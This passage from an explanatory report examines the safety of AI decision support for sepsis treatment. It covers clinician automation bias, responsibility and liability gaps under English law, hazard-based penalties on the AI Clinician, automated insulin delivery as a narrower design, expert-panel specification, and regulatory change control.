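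Training doesn't necessarily prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. According to NEJM Clinician, physicians whose version of GPT-4o's advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version had none.

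A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that incorrect advice reduced clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. In ten of eleven studies, clinicians' existing attitude to AI influenced whether they accepted its recommendations. A clinician's general attitude to AI doesn't depend on whether a particular recommendation is right, so it is a poor basis for a safety check.

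People may also accept recommendations they distrust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI, but more on its correct advice than on its incorrect advice. They may have done better because they were specialists judging images in their own field.

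Agreement with a wrong suggestion isn't always over-reliance, because doctors can make the same mistake without help. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, allowed for this by generating AI suggestions in every consultation but showing them in only some. When the leading suggestion was wrong, it matched 56% of doctors' first diagnoses if it was shown and 39% if it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all 260 consultations, doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one 75% of the time when they saw the AI's suggestions and 62% when they didn't. A tool that misleads some doctors can therefore still improve diagnosis overall.

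The 39% also shows a limit of human review. A clinician is a poor check on errors that the clinician would have made anyway.

### The responsibility gap

When advice does harm a patient, it may be unclear who deserves the blame. Burton and colleagues analyse this responsibility gap using two conditions for moral responsibility that go back to Aristotle:

- **Control:** the person has enough control over an action for it to reflect what they intended.
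- **Knowledge:** the person understands the action and its likely consequences. Ignorance caused by negligence is no excuse.

Suppose an advisory system whose reward counts only survival recommends a high dose of vasopressor. The doctor follows the advice, and the patient survives but loses several fingers because the drug cut off their blood supply. The doctor had the final decision and could have refused, but wanted a treatment that balanced survival against other harms. The system was optimized only for survival, and the doctor couldn't change that goal and may not have known about it.

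The developers are in a similar position. They didn't want patients to lose fingers, but the reward left out some of what they wanted, so the advice didn't fully reflect their intentions. They also couldn't predict which patients it would harm. An incomplete specification therefore weakens both conditions for the developers as well as the clinician.

Burton and colleagues consider the responsibility gap narrower for an advisory system than for a self-driving car, because a person still makes the final choice. They suggest using reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting judgements and principles until they fit together, to give designers more control over what they build. Habli and colleagues want assessments of blame to include developers and safety engineers as well as clinicians, although they think none of these people fully meets the traditional conditions for blame.

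Doctors who don't know how a system works may also be unable to explain what went wrong. In the UK, a statutory duty of candour requires healthcare providers to tell patients about serious safety incidents, apologise and give an account of the known facts. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, imagine a confused 58-year-old woman whom an AI triage system classes as low risk for sepsis. Staff see other patients first, and she goes into septic shock. The system relied heavily on heart rate, and her beta-blockers had slowed hers. The supplier refuses to disclose how the system works, so investigators can't find out why it gave so little weight to her confusion, and the hospital can tell her what happened but not why.

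### Who pays when advice does harm?

Legal liability is separate from blame. In English law, a patient injured by a doctor's negligence can claim compensation from the doctor, and usually from the hospital too. The hospital is liable under a rule called vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for their employees' negligence at work even if the employers did nothing wrong.

Software can't be negligent in law because it is not a legal person, so the hospital can't be vicariously liable for it. Burton and colleagues call the result a liability gap. Consider two hospitals:

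- At the first, a consultant negligently advises a junior doctor to give too much fluid. The junior reasonably follows the advice, and the patient is injured. The hospital is liable for the consultant's negligence.
- At the second, software gives the same advice, and the junior reasonably follows it. The junior has not been negligent, so the hospital has no employee's negligence to answer for. Unless the hospital was itself at fault, for example in choosing or maintaining the software, the patient may have no claim against it.

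If the junior should have noticed the error, the patient can claim in both cases. The gap appears only when it was reasonable to rely on the software, so it is smaller for advisory systems than for fully autonomous ones.

The patient could try to claim from the manufacturer instead. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the patient must prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Burton and colleagues thought the Act unlikely to cover software unless the supplier provided it on a physical medium. A manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after the product left its control, or if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for it to discover the defect. The patient could also sue for negligence, but would have to show that the manufacturer should have foreseen the risk, which is hard when the harm comes from a requirement nobody thought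 of.

Burton and colleagues propose that Parliament should treat an autonomous system as if it were a person, solely to make the hospital using it liable for the harm it causes, as an employer would be. They argue that otherwise the law rewards hospitals for replacing staff with software, even when the software is more dangerous. Parliament has already addressed this problem for automated cars by making insurers liable under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018.

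By 2026, the proposal had not become law. In July of that year, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which explains how existing law applies. It is guidance and does not bind the courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the taskforce concluded that English law can resolve most disputes about AI without new legislation, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee. It also concluded that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have.

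A clear court ruling doesn't necessarily close the liability gap, because the court could decide that nobody owes the patient anything. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final statement expands on non-delegable duties, which an organisation can't escape by giving the work to someone else. These duties could be important for hospitals, but courts will have to decide how far they apply to advice from software.

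A doctor who follows bad advice from an AI tool may be negligent, and so may one who doesn't use a tool that competent colleagues rely on. *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Choudhury, 2022) describes a survey of 265 US clinicians in which the lack of accountability for AI was a major obstacle to using it. Some respondents suggested that patients should sign a waiver, which would leave injured patients to bear the cost.

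Choudhury warns that if clinicians alone are accountable, they will follow AI only when it agrees with their own judgement and standard protocols. The advice then adds little, which is the first half of the dilemma. Ibrahim and Hudson consider it unsustainable to make clinicians carry the whole liability for systems they can't interpret, and want hospitals and developers to share it.

### When does review work?

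Requiring clinicians to understand everything about a tool would be unreasonable. Few doctors could explain in detail how a blood analyser works, yet they use its results every day. An intensive care physician quoted in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* wanted AI to be an extension of the physical examination, "just like ultrasound…but with more caution". Doctors' own reasoning is also partly hidden. Burton and colleagues point out that the explanations doctors give may be rationalisations after the event.

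The caution is justified. Doctors can reasonably trust a blood analyser without understanding it because it has a narrow job and other people have tested it against a clear specification. A laboratory can check its potassium reading against a sample of known concentration. A recommended dose of vasopressor cannot be checked this way, because it depends on a judgement about which risks are worth taking.

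Clinicians are most useful as a check when they have information the system lacks, such as cold hands or crackling lungs noticed at the bedside. A doctor approving recommendations from an office works from much the same record as the software. Participants in both Sivaraman studies worked from written information and couldn't examine patients, so those experiments may underestimate what review can achieve on a ward.

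Checking the advice also has to be easier than working out the treatment. A doctor can spot a tenfold overdose in seconds, but deciding whether 500 ml of fluid is better than 250 ml takes about as long as choosing the dose unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this. Telling clinicians what the system is designed to optimise and what information it lacks would probably help more. A doctor who knows that the reward depends only on survival has a reason to consider other harms, such as damage to the patient's fingers.

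The reviewer needs enough time and authority to reject the tool's advice, and a colleague to ask when unsure. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, junior physicians asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior physicians 28%. This helped the juniors stop or escalate about as much unsafe advice as the seniors did. A hospital that gives the tool to junior staff at night when nobody senior is available would lose that protection.

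When experts disagree about treatment, even a clinician who reviews the system's recommendations well is making a choice that the specification left open, not correcting an error. For example, if the system recommends an early vasopressor, the doctor on duty may refuse it because they prefer more fluid, and the doctor on the next shift may accept it.

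## Which methods narrow the gap, and at what cost?

Doctors who can't agree on the best dose for a septic patient can often agree that a particular dose would be dangerous. A developer can therefore specify what the system must not do and leave the ideal treatment undefined. Other methods simplify the system's task, settle hard cases in advance, or correct the specification once the system is in use. All of these methods have drawbacks. Burton and colleagues observe that the measures already in use for self-driving cars and the AI Clinician work largely by reducing what people wanted the system to do.

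### Specifying what must not happen

AMLAS, the safety guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, sets out a procedure for this. The developer starts with the hazards of the whole system, meaning the situations that could harm a patient, and works out how the learned model could contribute to each one. The developer then writes a safety requirement to control this contribution and has experts review it or test it in simulation. After that, the developer prepares the data, trains the model, verifies it and deploys it. If a stage fails, the developer may have to return to an earlier one, even to the requirement. Each of the six stages adds to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

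The best example for sepsis is *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, in which a team including some of the AI Clinician's developers applied part of this procedure to the AI Clinician. They had no expert consensus on treatment and no good simulator, so they relied on expert opinion and earlier research. They defined four hazardous scenarios, covering too little and too much of each treatment. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how full the circulation is.

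| Scenario | Patient | Unsafe choice | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 times (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP of 55 or less, CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose (over 240 ml an hour) | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

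The team then retrained the AI Clinician. They kept the reward for survival, but subtracted 30 points whenever a decision in the training records matched one of the scenarios. They found by trial and error that 30 points were needed to change the system's advice.

| | Unsafe choices in 984,269 decisions | Compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | – |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 6.6% fewer |
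| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 11.9% fewer |

(The counts for the four scenarios add up to exactly 1,000 more than the clinicians' total. Some decisions may fit two scenarios.)

Less than half of this modest improvement over clinicians came from the penalty, since the original system already made fewer unsafe choices than they did. The retrained system still made almost 19,000 of the choices its developers had called unsafe.

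One likely reason is that a penalty lowers the score of an unsafe choice but doesn't forbid it. The original AI Clinician scored survival as +100 and death as −100, so each percentage point in the chance of survival was worth 2 points. If the retrained version used the same scale, a 30-point penalty would cancel out a gain of 15 percentage points. The system would still make an unsafe choice if it estimated a larger benefit than that, and such estimates can be badly wrong. The original system also gave the same advice to everyone in a group of similar patients. If the new one did too, patients on both sides of a threshold could get the same advice.

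A developer could instead delete the unsafe options before the system chooses, or have a monitor like the temporal-logic one described earlier block them. Either method would bring the count to zero but make the thresholds much more important.

### Are the thresholds right?

The team acknowledges that low and high blood pressure have no clear thresholds, and that CVP is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs. They repeated the comparison between clinicians and the original AI Clinician using a range of blood pressure thresholds. The AI made fewer unsafe choices throughout, except in scenario C, where the difference was not statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't depend on one exact threshold, but a developer who wants to forbid unsafe choices still has to pick one.

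Other teams have picked very different limits. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) describes a sepsis system with a lactate safety limit of 8.5 mmol/L, chosen partly as a compromise to avoid restricting the system too much during training. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a different group of patients, starts to penalise lactate at 2.0 and penalises any MAP above 85. A lactate of 5 would be well within the first limit but would incur three quarters of the maximum lactate penalty under the second.

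Some of the "unsafe" choices were probably appropriate. In scenario A, clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. These patients tended to have better organ function and lower lactate, so their doctors may have decided to tolerate a low reading because they were otherwise fairly well. Some patients were probably receiving end-of-life care, although the team had tried to exclude them. In scenario B, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for example when a brain haemorrhage has caused arteries in the brain to narrow. A penalty teaches the system to avoid these choices along with the real mistakes. The team didn't check whether patients did worse after the choices it had labelled unsafe.

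The retrained system recommended more low-dose vasopressors, possibly to correct low blood pressure that doctors had left untreated. But under scenario A, even the smallest dose avoids the penalty, so the count of unsafe choices doesn't show whether the new advice is better treatment or a token dose that satisfies the rule.

It is also unclear whether the penalties reduce survival. The estimated value of the system's policy fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. The team points out that some fall was inevitable because the new score includes penalties that the old one didn't. If 100 means certain survival, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost no septic patients died, which is not believable. These figures have the same weaknesses as the off-policy estimates for the original AI Clinician, so they can't support the team's conclusion that safety improved without harming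 performance.

### Sudden changes in dose

A related project dealt with sudden changes in vasopressor dose, which doctors normally avoid without being told to. Noradrenaline has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a system similar to the AI Clinician and counted the patients for whom it would jump between no vasopressor and the highest of its five dose levels in a single step.

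They then made two changes. They told the system how much the dose had changed since the previous step, and they added a penalty to the formula that training minimises:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for any change of up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and λ determines how steeply it rises after that. These were the results for 2,160 test patients:

| Policy | Patients with a sudden change | Estimated value |
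|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 7.16 |
| Learned | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Learned, with the two changes | 170 (7.9%) | 8.07 |

This worked much better than the penalties in the AI Clinician project, reducing sudden changes by more than three quarters. One reason may be that the first learned policy made such changes far more often than doctors did, so there was more to correct. The first policy had an estimated advantage of 3.74 points over clinicians, but the safer one had an advantage of only 0.91. If these estimates are reliable, reducing one kind of mistake removed about three quarters of the benefit. They come from a model of how patients respond to treatment, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

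The limit of 0.75 also leaves a loophole. The typical dose is 0.04 at the lowest level above zero and 0.786 at the highest, so a jump from one to the other is a change of 0.746. That just avoids the penalty, although it is almost as abrupt as going from no dose to the highest level.

A follow-up, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), showed how a team can look for such hazards systematically. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers asked what would happen if each step of treatment were missing, unnecessary, late or incorrect. They found six hazards in giving vasopressors. For one of these, a sudden dose change, they listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked line to a doctor who accepts bad advice too readily.

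Their method normally includes another prompt, "early", but they left it out because researchers were still debating whether early vasopressors help. Nobody can define "too early" in a hazard analysis if the experts don't know what it means. Specifying what must not happen therefore works only for the part of the intention that people already agree on.

The analysis led to a requirement that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice". The team judged that the modified policy met this requirement, although it made sudden changes for nearly three times as many patients as clinicians did. Another hospital could reasonably disagree, because nobody had specified how close the policy had to be.

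Hazard-based limits address the unpredictability of the system itself. Developers don't have to foresee everything it might recommend if they can rule out the most harmful recommendations. But the limits also exclude any benefit that lies beyond them, including the right treatment for unusual patients, and setting them takes a lot of work. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, discussed AMLAS with two companies that make health AI, one for breast screening and one for predicting emergency admissions. Both accepted the idea, but neither had explicitly derived its model's requirements from the hazards of the wider system. They mostly judged safety by accuracy. One company said that engineers may see safety as extra work that distracts from their main job.

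### Giving the system an easier job

A developer can also narrow the gap by limiting what the system is meant to do. Makers of self-driving cars do this when they restrict a car to mapped streets or to certain stretches of motorway in good weather. In medicine, the most successful example is probably automated insulin delivery.

People with type 1 diabetes don't produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it for life. An automated system links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump, and an algorithm adjusts the dose as the readings change. The system's job is unusually easy to specify because international guidelines define a target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L and the sensor measures glucose every few minutes. A poor dose shows up in the readings within hours, whereas the AI Clinician had to learn from whether a patient was alive 90 days later.

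A randomised trial at 32 centres, *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, compared an earlier generation of these systems with injections. Among people whose glucose had been poorly controlled, HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the past few months, fell by 0.7 percentage points more with the automated system. Among people with better control, the share of time spent with low glucose, which can be dangerous within minutes, was 4.8 percentage points lower with the system.

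For current systems, Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ*, followed 213 adults at a London NHS trust. This is the average share of time they spent in the target range:

| System | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medtronic 780G | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| Tandem Control-IQ | 59.3% | 67.0% |
| Omnipod 5 | 51.9% | 67.5% |

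The study had no comparison group, and the three systems use different sensors, so the figures don't show which system is best. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) found similar benefits in type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Their paper, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automated systems added about 22 percentage points of time in the normal range, or more than five hours a day.

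Not everyone reaches an agreed range. In *Transitioning to Omnipod 5®*, which enrolled 94 adults, only 43.2% were spending at least 70% of their time in range after 180 days, up from 12.5%. The pump also needs a target within the range, so the range alone is an incomplete specification. The target, a setting on the device, averaged 6.6 mmol/L among the 74 young people in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* (DeSalvo, Linde and colleagues, 2026). A lower target leaves less room before glucose becomes dangerously low, so someone still has to choose how much risk to accept.

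### Meals and exercise

Most commercial automated insulin delivery systems still depend on users to announce meals and physical activity. A glucose reading of 7 mmol/L calls for different doses before a large dinner and before a long run, and the sensor can't detect which is coming. Users often forget to enter a meal or misjudge its carbohydrate content.

*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that detect meals automatically. The median algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were real meals. For someone who eats three meals a day, those rates would mean missing two or three meals a week and giving insulin for one or two that never happened. Detection also took 25 to 40 minutes, by which time glucose is already rising. In one simulation with a 40-minute delay, glucose control was worse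 than when users announced their meals.

Small trials are more encouraging. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a study of 16 adolescents at a camp who used three versions of an open-source system for three days each. Their glucose was in range about 80% to 83% of the time whether or not they announced meals, but the study was too small to rule out a difference. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a trial of a fully automatic system in 26 people on dialysis, a group whose glucose is hard to control. They spent 52.8% of their time in range, compared with 37.7% on their usual treatment. This is a clear improvement, but well below what the London patients achieved while announcing their meals.

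### A narrower system for sepsis

A developer could build something similar for septic shock. A doctor would decide that the patient needs noradrenaline and set a target MAP of 65, a maximum dose and a maximum change. The system would then adjust the drip to keep the pressure near 65. Like glucose, blood pressure can be measured continuously, and noradrenaline acts quickly enough for the system to correct its mistakes.

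Such a system would be much easier to specify and test than the AI Clinician. Narrowing the function gives designers fewer situations to describe, so it mainly addresses the unpredictable operating context. It also transfers fewer decisions to the system. But the system would not help a hospital with disputed treatment decisions. Doctors would still have to make the decisions they find hardest, such as whether to give more fluid, when to start a vasopressor and whether 65 is the right target for a particular patient.

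Narrowing the job doesn't remove every hazard. If the patient is bleeding internally, the system could keep the MAP at 65 by steadily raising the dose, and the normal reading would hide the bleeding. The dose limit would eventually stop the increases, but someone would have to realise in advance that a rising dose is itself a warning and should trigger an alert.

### Agreeing on what people want

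Burton and colleagues propose using reflective equilibrium, a method developed mainly by the philosopher John Rawls, to decide what a system should do in difficult cases when the developer can't avoid those decisions. People compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles, and revise either until the two fit together acceptably.

For a clinical system, Burton and colleagues suggest a panel with clinical, technical and legal knowledge, whose members don't stand to gain from any particular answer. The panel should focus on boundary cases, where hazards typically arise. Developers can find such cases by running the system in simulation, and then vary their details to see where the panel's judgements change.

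Suppose the panel considers a woman with sepsis whose MAP is 53. She is passing urine normally, her last lactate result was normal, and nobody has started treatment for her blood pressure. The discussion might go like this:

1. The doctor and nurse on the panel say that they would examine her and repeat the reading before giving any drug.
2. This conflicts with the safety engineer's draft principle, based on scenario A, that no patient with a MAP below 55 should go untreated.
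3. The developer explains that the system has her lactate and urine output, but can't tell whether she is alert or whether her hands are cold.
4. The panel changes the principle. No patient with a MAP below 55 should go unattended, but if the lactate and urine output are normal, the system should ask for an immediate examination instead of recommending a drug.
5. The panel then varies the case. At a MAP of 42, everyone would treat her at once, so the rule needs a lower limit. If the lactate result is eight hours old, they decide that the system should treat it as missing.
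6. Finally, they suppose that she has chosen comfort care. Nobody would want the system to recommend a vasopressor, so it needs to know the goals of her treatment before it applies the rule at all.

The panel has expanded the rule from one number to several conditions and an additional input, and the rule now accounts for two of the good reasons for leaving a low blood pressure untreated. The panel has also recorded why each condition is there, which will help anyone who later wants to change it.

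The panel might not agree on the next case. Suppose a patient still has low blood pressure after 1.5 litres of fluid, and half the panel would give more fluid while the other half would start a vasopressor. Burton and colleagues say that if the panel can't find an acceptable response, the developer may have to restrict where the system operates or design it differently. For this patient, the system could make no recommendation, or it could present both treatments and leave the choice to the doctor. Either approach is more honest than averaging the panel's votes, but it gives doctors the least help with the cases they are most unsure about.

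Agreement also doesn't prove that the panel is right. A panel of intensive care doctors and a panel of emergency doctors might settle on opposite rules, and both could be consistent. One check would be to give the same cases to two panels that haven't met and compare their answers. Burton and colleagues sketch the method but don't test it. They warn that the process needs firm limits to keep up with changes in the technology, and say a regulator would ideally oversee it.

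Asking a wider group can reveal requirements that a panel of experts would miss. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* describes interviews and simulations for an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care. One resulting requirement was that staff must keep practising their own skills so that they can take over when the pump fails. Another was that the system "shall avoid alert fatigue", which is sensible but can't be tested until someone specifies a number of alerts per shift.

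When decisions move from clinicians to software, judgements that doctors used to make one patient at a time have to be made in advance. With this method, a panel at least makes them openly. The hospital gives up the panel's time and some of the freedom to judge each case afresh.

### Revising the specification after release

Even a good panel will miss cases, and those it gets right may change as new treatments and diseases appear. Burton and colleagues therefore expect developers to keep amending the specification once they see how the system behaves in real use. They propose updating the safety case from monitoring data. The developer states what the system assumes about its patients and surroundings, checks these assumptions against what happens on the ward, and acts when one proves false.

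Jia and colleagues suggest testing whether deaths from sepsis change significantly, but this would be slow. Suppose 20% of a hospital's septic patients die, and a new system raises that to 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the hospital would need data on about 6,500 patients from before the system arrived and 6,500 from after. If it treated 500 such patients a year, it would take 13 years to collect the second group, and by then its treatment would have changed in many other ways.

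Monitoring is more useful when it tracks frequent events that the safety case makes claims about. If the case claims that sudden dose changes are rare, the hospital can count them every week. It could also count how often doctors reject the system's advice and ask them why. If doctors rejected it ten times because the patient had swollen legs, the hospital would learn, long before the death rate changed, that the system was missing an input. Monitoring can also begin when a new hospital adopts the system. The breast screening company that Laher and colleagues interviewed runs its model at each new site and recalibrates it if necessary.

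In England, NHS standards already require a safety case, a hazard log and continued monitoring for health software. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, points out that these standards were written for software that always gives the same output for the same input. They don't define what evidence a developer should provide about model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practices change. A hospital can therefore comply with the standards without a good way to notice that its AI system is getting worse.

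### What the law lets a developer change

A developer who finds a problem can't always just fix it, because a regulator may have approved the earlier version. In UK and EU law, the manufacturer's statement of what its software is for, called the intended purpose, helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device, which risk category it belongs to and what evidence the manufacturer must provide.

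The intended purpose is a short specification with legal force. "Supports the management of sepsis" would cover almost anything. "Suggests noradrenaline doses to intensive care doctors treating adults with septic shock, except those with brain injury or receiving comfort care" excludes several of the patients for whom the AI Clinician's safety scenarios were wrong. The narrower statement is easier to support with evidence, but the manufacturer can sell the product for fewer patients. The exclusions also work only if the hospital follows them, and a busy ward may forget one and use the system for a patient with a brain injury.

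The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some changes to AI products in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. In 2019, the FDA began consulting on how manufacturers could update AI products already in use. Congress gave it explicit authority to approve these plans in 2022, and the agency published final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

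A plan for a sepsis system might let the manufacturer retrain the model every year on data from recent patients, provided the new version makes no more sudden dose changes than the old one. The system can then keep up with gradual changes in patients and practice, which are part of what makes its operating context unpredictable. The drawback is that evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A yearly update could pass every test in the plan and still change the advice for many patients.

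The manufacturer also has to describe the changes in the plan before it knows what will go wrong. The plan can cover new data and adjusted thresholds, which are easy to predict. But if doctors' rejections show that the system needs leg swelling as an input, and the plan doesn't include that change, the manufacturer may have to go back to the FDA. Until the FDA approves the change, the hospital can narrow the system's use or rely on its doctors to notice what the system misses.
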